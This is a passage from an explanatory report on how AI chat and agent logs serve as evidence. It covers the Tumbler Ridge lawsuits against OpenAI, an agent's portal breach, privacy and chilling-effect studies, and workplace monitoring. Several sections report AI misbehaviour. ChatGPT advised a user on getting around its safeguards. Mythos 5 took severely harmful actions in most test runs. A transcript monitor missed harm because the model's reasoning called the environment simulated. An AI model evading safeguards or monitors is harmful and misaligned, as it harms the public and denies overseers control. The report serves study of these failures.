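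OpenAI's email also shows how an injured party can depend on someone else's log. The company told the agency that it had found "no evidence that the model accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials". The agency could not check this claim from the email alone, but OpenAI offered to provide supporting evidence. A full record of the agent's commands and the replies it received would support the claim well. The portal's own server records, if the agency still had them, would be a more independent check.

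Keeping the log did not prevent the other delay, which was in notifying Services Australia. OpenAI had already documented the breach roughly a month before it told the agency, and during that time the agency did not know that its portal had a security flaw.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooter's two accounts

In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI employees knew about disturbing conversations months before anyone was hurt. The company flagged and banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, after she had repeatedly described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), an article about the lawsuit on the Chinese technology site IT之家, cites a Wall Street Journal report that employees discussed whether to call the police. The company decided not to, and she set up another account and kept using ChatGPT.

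On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) puts the number of injured at 27. That spring, Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not alerted the police to the banned account.

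Families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), people who were at the school during the shooting, including students, teachers and a principal, filed another 30 complaints in federal court in San Francisco on September 2. The plaintiffs accuse the defendants of failing to notify law enforcement and of aiding and abetting the shooting. The plaintiffs in the newer cases also allege that executives put the company's public image ahead of public safety. British Columbia's government has also sued, alleging negligence.

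*OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reported that OpenAI had filed dozens of motions to dismiss by September 18. Meanwhile, some of the conversations were leaking. That fall, two Mother Jones articles reported that ChatGPT had praised an ammunition device Van Rootselaar had made with a 3D printer and had advised her on getting around its own safeguards.

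### What Judge Corley unsealed

OpenAI and Altman asked the court to keep the chats in the case files secret. In US courts, a party that wants to seal such material generally has to overcome a tradition of public access. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ruled that the defendants had not given specific, compelling reasons for sealing the chats. She called a "blanket" request "particularly inappropriate" because the press had already reported many of the conversations. The Canadian Press describes her responses to individual arguments, including one from the plaintiffs.

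| Argument for secrecy | Who made it | Corley's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy law in British Columbia restricts how online platforms may use the shooter's information | OpenAI | The reference to the law was too vague, and in more than a month no person or body in the province had asserted a privacy interest |
| The police are still investigating the shooting | OpenAI | Neither the Royal Canadian Mounted Police nor the province had asked for sealing, and the province opposed it |
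| The US Stored Communications Act prohibits disclosing users' electronic communications | OpenAI | OpenAI had not shown that the act applies to ChatGPT |
| Some of the chats may contain sexual content involving a minor | The plaintiffs | The case is centrally about how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems |

Corley allowed narrow redactions that the plaintiffs had requested. They cover "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons, and, according to IT之家, material about living people. She ordered the release of the rest on December 8. She gave the two sides 14 days to meet about a "narrowly tailored" proposal for filing the weapons conversations under seal.

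The ruling is convincing on the police investigation, since the police could have asked for secrecy themselves and had not. The silence of private individuals is weaker evidence, because someone Van Rootselaar mentioned to ChatGPT may not know that their name is in the files. Users whose chats were in the 20 million-log sample likewise could not object to something they didn't know about. The redactions for living people should reduce that problem. The ruling on the Stored Communications Act is also limited, because Corley found only that OpenAI had failed to prove its point, so another company could raise the argument again with better support.

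The decision concerns conversations that were already in court papers, in a case about what those conversations contained. It does not give the public a general right to read people's chats. It is a separate question whether a living user could have used privilege to keep similar chats out of a case.

### One log, two explanations

A less redacted version of OpenAI's motion to dismiss became public on December 7. The company denies that it has a therapist's "special duty to warn", which applies when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). It also accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the chats selectively. By its count, ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

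Those totals show that the safeguards often worked, but not what ChatGPT wrote when it didn't refuse, which is what the plaintiffs complain about. They may also help the plaintiffs, because a jury might reasonably ask why nobody looked at the second account of a user who triggered 1,800 refusals. The answer depends on when the refusals happened, which account they came from and whether any employee saw them. A full log with dates could show the first two, and OpenAI's internal messages might show the third.

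The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, accuses ChatGPT of coaching him, and OpenAI has defended itself in a similar way. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's reply that a "full reading of his chat history" shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death. The company said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about suicidal thoughts going back years before he used it.

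Reading the full logs is better than relying on a few excerpts from either side, but it can't establish cause in the way OpenAI suggests. A log can show that someone had suicidal thoughts before using a chatbot and that the chatbot recommended help, but the chatbot's other answers could still have made the danger worse. To decide whether ChatGPT caused a death or a shooting, a court has to consider what would probably have happened without it, which logs don't record.

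Anthropic's researchers could return Mythos 5 to an earlier point, change one piece of evidence and count how often the model behaved differently. The Tumbler Ridge court will not be able to do that with a person. If OpenAI still has the same versions of the model, experts could rerun Van Rootselaar's prompts and learn whether the worst answers were typical or rare. That would be useful evidence about whether OpenAI had designed the product carefully, but it would do little to explain why she went to the school.

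A log is better evidence of practical help than of motive. If ChatGPT gave a user technical advice and the police found a device that matched it, a court could fairly conclude that the user followed the advice. It is much harder to tell whether friendly replies made the user more willing to act. Family members, doctors, classmates and other websites may have influenced that decision, and most of those exchanges and pages will not be in any chat log.

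The log may also have a large gap near the end. The plaintiffs say that a ChatGPT update in the fall of 2025 made it easier for Van Rootselaar to obtain violent content. OpenAI replies that she disliked the new version, wrote that she would switch to other AI tools, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by more than 90%. If so, many of her later conversations may have been with other companies, which set their own retention periods and may have deleted them. OpenAI presents the drop as evidence in its favor, but it also means that OpenAI's records may show little of what she was reading and planning in the months before the shooting.

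Agents' logs have similar but smaller gaps. In an example from Ezell and colleagues, the log of an agent operating a web browser may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a website's data collection policy in an earlier session. That information may be on the user's computer or with the website's owner, so an investigator may lack relevant information even with everything the AI company stored.

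### When nobody acts on the log

Storing a log does not stop the event it records. OpenAI had a record of the Medicare breach for weeks before its security team documented it. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI had logs of the conversations and banned the account, but did not tell the police.

Logs can still help prevent the next incident if someone studies them. Anthropic used its transcripts to build a simulated version of the failed cybersecurity tests, which it now runs before releasing new models. It had no such test before the incidents. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were fake. This time they were right, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

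A log can help prevent harm the first time only if a person or an automated monitor reads it in time to act. Anthropic tested several automated monitors on the old transcripts. New monitors that can halt a run caught the behavior reliably. Another new type, which reviews transcripts afterward, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because the reasoning text led it to classify the environment as simulated. When researchers removed that text, it flagged about half. An investigator would want to keep the reasoning text, but a monitor may miss more harm if it relies on that text than if the text is withheld.

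An AI company can monitor its own test runs with little loss of privacy, but monitoring consumer chats means examining the conversations of millions of people who will never hurt anyone. It also achieves little unless the company decides what to do about the few conversations that look dangerous. OpenAI's report to the FBI about Darren Zhou led police to a man who was already sending his ex-girlfriend anonymous messages. Van Rootselaar's chats may have been harder to judge in June 2025, because many people write about violence without intending any. A call to the police would have given them a chance to investigate, though no one can know whether it would have prevented the shooting eight months later.

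The motions to dismiss, which were still pending on December 8, could affect how carefully companies review chats. If OpenAI wins on the duty to warn, a company could read a frightening conversation, ban the user and tell nobody without being liable. If it loses, companies will have more reason to call the police, but they may also see a risk in employing people to read chats, because each warning a reviewer misses or dismisses could become evidence in a lawsuit. A law requiring companies to report specific, credible threats would give reviewers a clearer rule than the one OpenAI's employees had to argue about. It would need to cover threats that a company's systems flag as well as those its staff read, or companies could avoid the duty by not reading the flagged chats.

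## Whether people hold back when their conversations are kept

The candor objection is that people who know a company keeps their conversations will ask fewer frank questions. Lawyers and officials often assert this, but few people have tested it. Researchers have studied what people read and searched for after learning about government surveillance, and more recent work looks at what people tell chatbots. None of these studies directly measures the effect of a retention period, but together they suggest where that effect is likely to be large or small.

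### Four conditions for a chilling effect

Suppose a father in a custody dispute wants to ask ChatGPT whether he drinks too much. The record can deter him only if he knows that OpenAI keeps the chat, expects someone who matters to him, such as his ex-wife's lawyer, to read it, and fears what that person would do. He must also have something to withhold.

Any of these conditions can fail. He may not know that OpenAI stores the chat, or he may assume that no person will ever look at it. He may think that a contractor who doesn't know his name can't hurt him. Or he may drink only one beer a week and have nothing to hide. Because all four conditions must hold, the average effect across millions of users can be small even if the effect on a few is severe. If half of all users met each condition, independently of the others, only about 6% would meet all four.

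Instead of staying silent, the father could also ask on behalf of "a friend", leave out the custody case, use a temporary chat or see a doctor, who might help him more than ChatGPT would. If he invents a friend, he sends as many prompts as before, but the log becomes misleading. The number of prompts people send therefore doesn't measure how freely they write or what they lose when they use chatbots less.

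Chilling effects are hard to prove. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) recounts decades of doubt about them. In 1972 the US Supreme Court held that a "subjective 'chill'" was no substitute for a specific harm or threat of harm, and in 2013 it dismissed another challenge to surveillance as too speculative. Legal scholars pointed out that nobody can observe what a person would have said otherwise. People may also exaggerate how much they held back, or never mention that they did.

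### Reading and searching after the Snowden disclosures

On June 6, 2013, newspapers began to publish documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, had leaked. They described PRISM, a program for obtaining data from companies such as Google and Microsoft. The surveillance was years old, but most people had not known about it. Researchers could therefore compare how people behaved before and after they learned that the government might be reading their data.

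Penney chose 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects that the Department of Homeland Security associates with terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack". The articles received more than 81 million views from January 2012 to August 2014, and Penney used regression to estimate whether the level or trend of monthly views changed in June 2013.

Views fell immediately by 995,085 a month, more than 30% of the total for May 2013. However, the page on Hamas distorted the figures. It normally drew about 72,000 views a month, but it had 928,533 in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, when Israel was fighting Hamas in Gaza. Without that page, the immediate fall was just under 25%. The trend also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000.

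Even 25% is too high as an estimate of the chilling effect, because views of all English Wikipedia articles fell by about 15% at the same time. Penney argues that this leaves a fall of about 10% to explain. The study had no true control group, since the surveillance could affect anyone, so Penney used other sets of articles for comparison. The long-term decline is less certain than the immediate drop because it appears only when the Hamas page is left out. Interest in terrorism also rises and falls with the news, and the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may have raised the counts just before the disclosures.

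Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring what people did online. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). This is below the midpoint of 3, so the typical respondent leaned slightly toward reading about the subject anyway. Penney takes the result as a sign that monitoring may deter readers, and it may deter some of them.

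For *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker collected weekly Google search figures for 282 terms during 2013, in the United States and ten of its largest trading partners. Some terms came from the same government department's list, some were personally embarrassing, and others were popular searches. Almost 6,000 online workers each rated one term for how likely it was to get a person into trouble with the government or with a friend.

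Searches for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by roughly 10% after the disclosures. Searches for terms that might cause trouble with a friend fell by less, and that decline came from countries other than the United States. The second result is closer to most private chatbot use, because people are more likely to ask ChatGPT about an embarrassing illness than about a dirty bomb. That result gives little support to the idea that Americans stop asking personal questions when they learn that the government may be watching.

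The size of the fall in searches is uncertain. Google publishes an index from 0 to 100, not the number of searches. Penney gives the decline that Marthews and Tucker found as 5%. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a post on a New Zealand statistics blog, called it "a wild exaggeration" to say that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words, when the change was small. The effect may also not have lasted. Techdirt's *The Chilling Effect Of Mass Surveillance Quantified* reports that searches returned to their normal pace after a few months.

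*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* gives a reason to expect only a small effect. The study followed American web users from May 2013 to January 2014, mostly through data from Microsoft's search engine Bing and other web services. In the week after the first reports of Snowden's leaks, the share of users searching for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points. By comparison, the share searching for the British royal baby rose by 1.5 points on the day of his birth that July. Use of Tor, a system that hides a person's location and browsing, grew by up to 10%, but only in the third to fifth weeks.

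These results don't contradict the Wikipedia and Google studies, because avoiding an article takes less effort than installing Tor. But they suggest that many people met the first condition only briefly, because they heard about the surveillance and then stopped thinking about it.

A chatbot's retention period might deter people less than the Snowden disclosures did, for two reasons. The disclosures revealed government surveillance, whereas a retention notice tells people only that their chats are stored. People can also easily give up reading about suicide attacks, but someone with a lump or an unpaid tax bill needs an answer. On the other hand, a chat usually reveals far more than a search term, and people may learn the risk from what happens to others. *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (Penney, 2017) reports that people held back online even when the legal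 action was against others in their social networks. News stories about strangers' chats in court might have a similar, though probably weaker, effect.

### A chatbot that promised to forget

*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) tested whether people feel freer with a chatbot that claims to forget them. The researchers recruited 127 American adults online and randomly divided them into two groups. For 63 people, the chatbot introduced itself as a "friendly stranger" that would not remember the conversation. For the other 64, it was a "friendly companion" that would remember them, and it displayed the first conversation on screen at the second session.

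Each person had two short conversations about a day apart, one about hobbies and tastes and the other about loneliness, lost relationships and difficulty making friends. The researchers randomized the order. Both chatbots asked the same scripted questions, and an OpenAI model wrote brief acknowledgments of the answers. Afterward, participants rated the experience on scales from 1 to 7.

| Measure | Forgetting chatbot | Remembering chatbot | Statistically significant difference? |
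|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort, all conversations | 5.93 | 5.65 | No |
| Comfort when loneliness came first | 5.9 | 5.2 | Yes |
| Comfort when loneliness came second | 6.0 | 5.9 | No |
| Self-rated honesty, all conversations | 6.58 | 6.45 | No |
| Average words written per conversation | 84 | 71 | No |
| Enjoyment when loneliness came second | 4.8 | 5.7 | Yes |

The promise to forget made people more comfortable when the chatbot asked about loneliness at the first meeting. If they had talked about music and cooking the day before, the difference in comfort disappeared, and they enjoyed the loneliness conversation more with the chatbot that remembered them. Several people in the remembering group said the easy topics had helped them open up. This suggests any effect of a retention notice might be strongest the first time someone uses a chatbot and fade as they get used to it.

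People can feel comfortable without being candid, and the two measures closest to candor showed no clear effect. Both groups rated their own honesty near the top of the scale, which left little room for a difference. People wrote about 17% more to the forgetting chatbot, but that difference could be due to chance. With about 63 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of roughly half a standard deviation or more, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

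Some participants' comments suggest that the promise to forget made them more open. One person in the forgetting group wrote, "It wouldn't remember anything so I YOLO'd and shared personal info". Someone talking to the other chatbot was "hesitant to elaborate" on personal relationships and kept some answers vague. But the chatbots differed in more than memory, since one acted as a stranger and the other as a companion, and they advertised different benefits. Cox and colleagues also had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the promise to forget.

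The promise was also untrue, because the researchers logged what both groups typed to fix technical problems and count words, although they did not read it. A participant who felt able to be honest because "my thoughts were not collected and saved" was mistaken. People who used temporary chats during the 2025 preservation order were in much the same position. Their willingness to write freely depended on what they believed about storage, whatever the company actually did.

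### What users say and what they type

Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Most (82%) rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, and on average respondents doubted their conversations would stay private. Yet 47% said they often discussed health and wellness with ChatGPT, 35.3% personal finances and 12.7% legal matters. Together, these figures imply that at least 29% of respondents both considered chats sensitive and often discussed health and wellness.

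The survey also included an experiment in which each person judged 30 short scenarios where someone had shared their ChatGPT conversations. The researchers randomly varied seven details, including who received the chats, why, and whether the user had agreed. Only consent, anonymization and the removal of identifying information detectably affected whether people found the sharing appropriate. It didn't seem to matter whether the recipient was a hospital or a big technology company. The researchers didn't vary how long the chats were stored, so the experiment can't show whether people would prefer 30 days to five years.

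Logs give a better picture than surveys of what people type. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the ChatGPT histories of 300 people in the United States and four European countries, who requested copies and donated them. The histories contain about 825,000 prompt-and-answer pairs from December 2022 to January 2026. An OpenAI model labeled the topics and any personal data.

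In the early months, between 60% and 70% of the participants disclosed something personal. After OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, that share rose steadily to more than 90%. The personal data also became more varied. The share about health was 33% higher than in conversations on the older GPT-3.5 model, and the share about mental health was 19% higher. Overall, 35% of conversations contained personal data.

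This is good evidence that these users did not become more guarded as ChatGPT became part of their lives. It is weaker evidence that they became more open, because the main measure counts anyone who disclosed something at least once in a period. A person who sends 200 prompts a month has more chances to mention a diagnosis than one who sends 20, even if they are equally cautious. The labels were also imperfect. Karnam and colleagues checked a sample by hand and found that the model had identified personal data correctly 79% of the time.

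People wrote their donated chat histories before they knew a researcher would look at them, which is an advantage over most research on chatbots. Saha (2025), in *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, warns that users who believe someone is recording or studying their chats may become guarded. In Saha's earlier study of social media, some participants posted less often and expressed fewer emotions once they knew researchers were monitoring them. Unlike those participants, most chatbot users don't have a definite reader in mind.

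WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations, offers a rough comparison. It came from a service whose users knew in advance that their conversations would be shared. Karnam and colleagues compared 300 of its most active users with their own 300 donors. The WildChat users averaged 2.6 exchanges per conversation, while the donors averaged 6. The notice may have made people hold back, but the two groups chose different services and may have wanted different things from them. The notice didn't stop everyone from sharing sensitive details. Tran and colleagues cite research that found health conditions and even passport numbers in WildChat and similar collections.

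### Why worried people keep typing

People can call a conversation sensitive and still have it without contradicting themselves, as they do with their doctors. By "sensitive" they may mean that the information should go no further. But the respondents to Tran and colleagues' survey also doubted that their chats would stay private, so their behavior still needs an explanation.

One possible reason is that people don't know the details. A user may be vaguely suspicious about privacy without knowing how long the company keeps a chat, or that rating an answer can extend that time. If this is the main reason, a clear notice should change what people type.

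Another is resignation, the belief that the companies already have everything. *Tracing Users' Privacy Concerns Across the Lifecycle of a Romantic AI Companion* (Azam, Karim and Das, 2026) quotes a Reddit user who had already handed over an identity document "well over a dozen times" and thought that once more wouldn't matter. Someone who thinks this way would probably ignore a retention notice. But resignation fits the survey poorly, because Tran and colleagues' respondents on average refused to give chatbots access to their email, search history or devices, even in exchange for a subscription worth $200. People who had given up on privacy would have had little reason to refuse, although the offer was hypothetical and they lost nothing by turning it down.

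The third explanation is that the benefit outweighs the risk. A person with chest pain at midnight gets an answer immediately, while a lawsuit or leak is unlikely and would come later. Sharing the details can be sensible, since government requests to OpenAI have affected only a tiny share of accounts. Other people, such as contractors, are more likely to read the conversation, but they usually don't know the user. If this is the main reason people share, we would expect them to protect themselves more when doing so is easy and doesn't make the answer worse.

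A small study gives some support to that prediction. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) watched ten computer science students do office tasks, such as summarizing emails and searching a housing contract, with a simulated version of ChatGPT. The researchers planted names, addresses and social security numbers in the documents and did not tell the students the study was about privacy. In the first session, eight of the ten showed no sign of thinking about privacy and pasted in most of the sensitive details. One removed a few of them, and the last hardly used the chatbot.

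In the second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send certain identifying details. It offered to delete them, replace them with fake ones or make them more general. Nine students tried to send such details in their main tasks. Three used the panel to delete or alter everything it flagged, five did so for some of it, and one sent it all unchanged. The students said they kept details the chatbot needed and removed those that were irrelevant or easy to remove. One was pleased that deleting information had not affected the answer. Another admitted they didn't normally bother, but said the panel made it "easier to just click".

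The study is too small to estimate how common these behaviors are. The documents were invented, so the students had no real secrets at risk. The panel always came in the second session, when the students already knew the chatbot, and it warned them about the contents of a message, not about how long anyone would keep it. Even so, the students' behavior looks more like inattention and convenience than resignation. Most of them still asked their questions and left out only what the chatbot didn't need.

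People who misunderstand a privacy control may reveal more in conversations that are still kept. One student stopped disguising personal details after turning off the chatbot's memory and opting out of training, because the company had promised not to train on the text. Neither setting necessarily stops a company from storing a conversation.

The studies suggest that people value the answer and rarely think about the record. Many also don't know basic facts about how their conversations are stored. Telling them might change their behavior less than privacy advocates hope, unless the notice appears as they type and offers an easy alternative. The evidence for this is thin, since the clearest part comes from ten students.

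### The people missing from the logs

A log contains only what someone decided to type. If the father in the custody dispute never asks ChatGPT about his drinking, researchers who analyze the conversations can't tell that he held back a question.

When cautious users quit, the share of users who disclose personal information can rise even though nobody has become more candid. Suppose 80 of 100 users disclose personal information and 20 never do. If those 20 read a story about chats being used in court and quit, the share rises from 80% to 100%.

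Karnam and colleagues' collection is especially likely to leave out cautious people. Participants needed at least 100 conversations and 90 days of activity, and had to be willing to give researchers their histories for a few dollars. Chats they deleted or held in temporary mode are probably missing too, and people may delete chats or use temporary mode for the very subjects that worry them. The collection therefore shows that many regular users disclose a great deal, but not how many people tried ChatGPT, felt uneasy and left.

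Some people leave a chatbot service because of how it handles their conversations. Azam and colleagues collected 2,909 posts from Reddit communities about companion chatbots, which people use for romance, role-play and emotional support. One user canceled a subscription and deleted an account after a new policy seemed to allow the company to train on private chats. Another permanently deleted an account after the chatbot saved memories about social anxiety and a traumatic experience. A third compared stored memories to being under surveillance at home while talking with friends.

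The researchers searched for posts with words such as "privacy" and "delete account", so the collection can't show how common these reactions are. It does show that all four conditions can hold for real users. These people knew about the record, imagined someone reading or reusing it, and had told the chatbot things they would hate to see exposed. They also had some of the strongest reasons to want to talk. If keeping conversations drives away a small share of users, those users may lose much more than the average person.

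### A study that would answer the question

None of these studies randomly told some chatbot users how long a company would keep their words, or compared what people typed before and after the preservation order of May 2025. A before-and-after comparison would be informative, but it would have to account for the many users who probably never heard of the order. OpenAI could check whether Americans switched to or from temporary chats after it publicly complained about the order that June, and whether its business customers outside the order behaved differently. Outsiders could study donated chat histories from those months, but those probably wouldn't include the temporary and deleted chats that matter most.

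A randomized experiment would be better. A company or university could offer a working chatbot to volunteers and show each of them one of four notices, all true. Two of the notices would promise deletion after a day, and two would announce storage for two years. In each pair, one notice would state only how long the chat is kept, and the other would also name the people who might read it, such as safety reviewers or lawyers with a court order. Comparing the four groups would show whether people react to the length of storage or to the thought of someone reading the chat.

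The researchers would have to measure what people typed without undermining the promise to delete it. Software could label each message by topic and by whether it contained personal details, then save only the labels. The volunteers would need to know this, which might make all four groups a little more careful, but the differences between the groups would still be informative.

The experiment would need far more people than Cox and colleagues had. If 35% of conversations normally contain personal data, as in the donated histories, and a notice reduced that share by a tenth, the experiment would need about 2,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. A tenth is a reasonable effect to look for because Marthews and Tucker found a fall of roughly that size in sensitive Google searches.

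The researchers should count everyone who saw a notice, including those who then closed the window. They should also ask people later whether they left anything out, whether they took the question elsewhere and whether they got the help they needed. A father who asked his doctor instead has lost much less than one who asked nobody. The trial should run for several months, because the difference in comfort between the forgetting and remembering chatbots disappeared after one easy conversation.

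## How workers and officials behave when their records can be read

Employees and officials often know who might read their records, whereas the father in the custody dispute can only guess. A manager who decides an employee's pay may be able to see what she typed, and a city official can expect requests from reporters. Several researchers have run workplace studies in which they controlled who could watch, and economists have studied a committee of officials before and after it learned that the public would read its discussions. Little of this research involves AI, and none of it randomly varied how long an employer kept conversations. But unlike most research on ordinary chatbot users, it measures what people do when a particular reader has power over them.

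### An experiment with 450 remote workers

*Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2026) describes the closest experiment. Almog hired 450 American freelancers through the job platform Upwork in July 2025. Each worker sorted 50 blurred images into 16 categories, such as bear, clock and truck. After each choice, the software showed an AI system's suggestion. If the two differed, the worker could keep the first answer or switch. The workers knew that the AI was right 85% of the time.

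The job paid $10, and 30% of the workers would get a second job at double the pay. A human resources specialist scored the candidates. Almog told a randomly chosen third of the workers that the specialist would see only their share of correct answers. The others learned that the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist had instructions to favor those likely to be most accurate at the same task with the same AI, so they had no obvious reason to avoid good advice.

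| Measure | Specialist saw accuracy only | Specialist also saw reliance on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which the worker switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Switches as a share of disagreements with the AI | 64% | 56% |
| Correct answers before seeing the AI's suggestion | 55.3% | 56.1% (no significant difference) |
| Correct answers after seeing it | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who did better than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

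When workers' reliance on the AI was visible, it fell by 14%, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points. They spent about two seconds longer on their first choice, but those choices were no better, and they did not get better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog simulated the change by randomly canceling 14% of the other group's switches, the gain from using the AI shrank by almost exactly the same amount.

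Almog explains this behavior with a model in which *p* is the worker's confidence in her own answer and *κ* is the chance that the AI is right. If only accuracy counts, she should switch to the AI's answer whenever *p* is below *κ*. If she expects the evaluator to subtract *λ* points for each point of reliance on the AI, she should switch only when *p* is below *κ* − *λ*. When *p* is between those two thresholds, she knowingly keeps an answer that is more likely to be wrong than the AI's.

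Some of the rehired workers later rated other people's profiles, which gives a rough value for *λ*. Their pay depended partly on their eventual partner's accuracy. On average, they added one point for each percentage point of accuracy and took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of reliance on AI. With *κ* at 85% and *λ* at 36%, the threshold falls to 49%, so a worker who expected such an evaluator would overrule the AI whenever she was more sure than that of her own answer. The specialist may have been more lenient, but the workers' own ratings penalized AI use, which suggests that their fear was reasonable.

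Almog also tried to reassure half of the workers whose reliance on AI was visible by telling them that the specialist already knew about their strong record on Upwork. They behaved no differently from the rest, and many said the reassurance had raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI. When workers chose a trait for the firm to praise in public feedback, 25.8% picked confidence in their own judgment if the feedback would also mention their AI use, compared with 11.9% if it wouldn't. They seem to have worried about appearing unable to think for themselves.

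In an online experiment with 220 people, reported in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns*, Almog (2025) told half of them that a researcher would compare their AI use with the average during a video call of a minute or two. The comparison did not affect their pay, but they still used the AI 10% less than the other half, and their accuracy was again lower, by 2.7 points.

Neither experiment tested the effect of keeping conversations. Nobody typed a question, and the observer saw a percentage rather than anyone's words. The software also had to record every switch in both groups, so the experiments varied who would see the record, not whether it existed. A readable chat log could have a larger effect, because a prompt reveals much more than a percentage. The effect could also be smaller, because Almog's workers learned about the evaluator just before they started, while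 an employee who read a retention policy two years ago may never think about it. The results also show only how much people use AI, not whether those who keep using it write less frankly.

### Monitoring in factories and offices

Research on older kinds of monitoring shows that people who feel watched may hide good work as well as bad. For *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012), three students took jobs on the production lines of a huge mobile phone factory in southern China without telling their coworkers that they were researchers. The factory's open floors let managers see every line. The students found that operators had made useful changes to the official methods and hid them from managers. One worker explained that outsiders who caught the team breaking the rules to solve a problem would blame the problem on the rule-breaking.

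Bernstein had planned to make the lines more visible, but he tried curtains instead after an operator told an undercover researcher that her team could be much more productive behind them. For five months, two randomly chosen lines, each with a day shift and a night shift, worked inside curtains like those around hospital beds. Their average output rose from 216 to 240 defect-free units an hour, while output on the uncurtained lines stayed at about 218. Depending on the statistical model, the curtains added 15 to 25 units an hour, or roughly 7% to 12%. Only two physical lines had curtains, so something else about those lines might have contributed.

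With the curtain in place, managers still had hourly figures for output and quality, and teammates could see each other's methods more easily because nobody had to disguise them anymore. One of Bernstein's undercover researchers also worked behind it for the first five weeks. The operators' output depended on whether they believed managers could see them, not on whether anyone was observing them.

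This is a good argument for judging AI-assisted work by its results when someone can check them quickly. It works less well for judgments like the dehumidifier manager's. A tester can find a faulty phone within the hour, but the manager's mistake about the duty to report stayed hidden until a house burned down. In cases like this, the record of how someone reached the decision may be the only useful evidence.

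Across many workplaces, the average effects of monitoring are small. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined results from 70 samples. Monitoring had essentially no correlation with performance (−0.01, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one). It was associated with slightly more stress (0.11), slightly lower job satisfaction (−0.10) and slightly more counterproductive behavior (0.09), such as loafing, wasting the employer's resources and humiliating coworkers. A correlation of 0.1 accounts for only about 1% of the differences between people.

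Individual studies of misconduct have found opposite results. Siegel and colleagues cite research by Martin and colleagues (2016) and by Yost (2018) in which monitoring reduced counterproductive behavior, and two other studies in which it increased. Both results make sense, since an employee who expects to get caught may behave better, while one who feels distrusted may decide that the employer deserves less loyalty. The small average may therefore combine benefits in some workplaces with harm in others.

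Monitoring is also sometimes associated with better work. *The Invisible Eye?*, which reports two field studies, found that call quality was higher when electronic assessments were closer together. This is a correlation, so the frequent assessments may not have caused the higher quality. But a call center has clear standards for a good call, and managers could see from the assessments whether employees met them. Ravid, White and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers*, found no gain in performance when employers monitored people without an explicit purpose. Storing every prompt "just in case" is closer to this kind of monitoring than to the call center's assessments.

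### The Federal Reserve's tapes

Officials who want to keep their AI chats private argue that exposure would destroy frank discussion. The best evidence on this comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. Since the 1970s, its staff had taped the meetings to help write the minutes. Members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from politicians, the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the archives held transcripts of the recordings. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and to publish later ones after a five-year delay.

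The record had therefore existed all along, but members now knew about it and expected the public to read it. Greenspan had warned Congress that if members had to worry about publication, the record would become "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

In 2008 the economists Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found that members disagreed with the chairman less often after the 1993 change. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, used software to analyze what members said and found that meetings became more scripted, with more numbers and less back-and-forth. Some of this could have happened anyway, because the economy and the subjects they discussed were changing too. The researchers therefore compared newer members with experienced ones at the same meetings, reasoning that newcomers had more to gain or lose from what outsiders thought of them.

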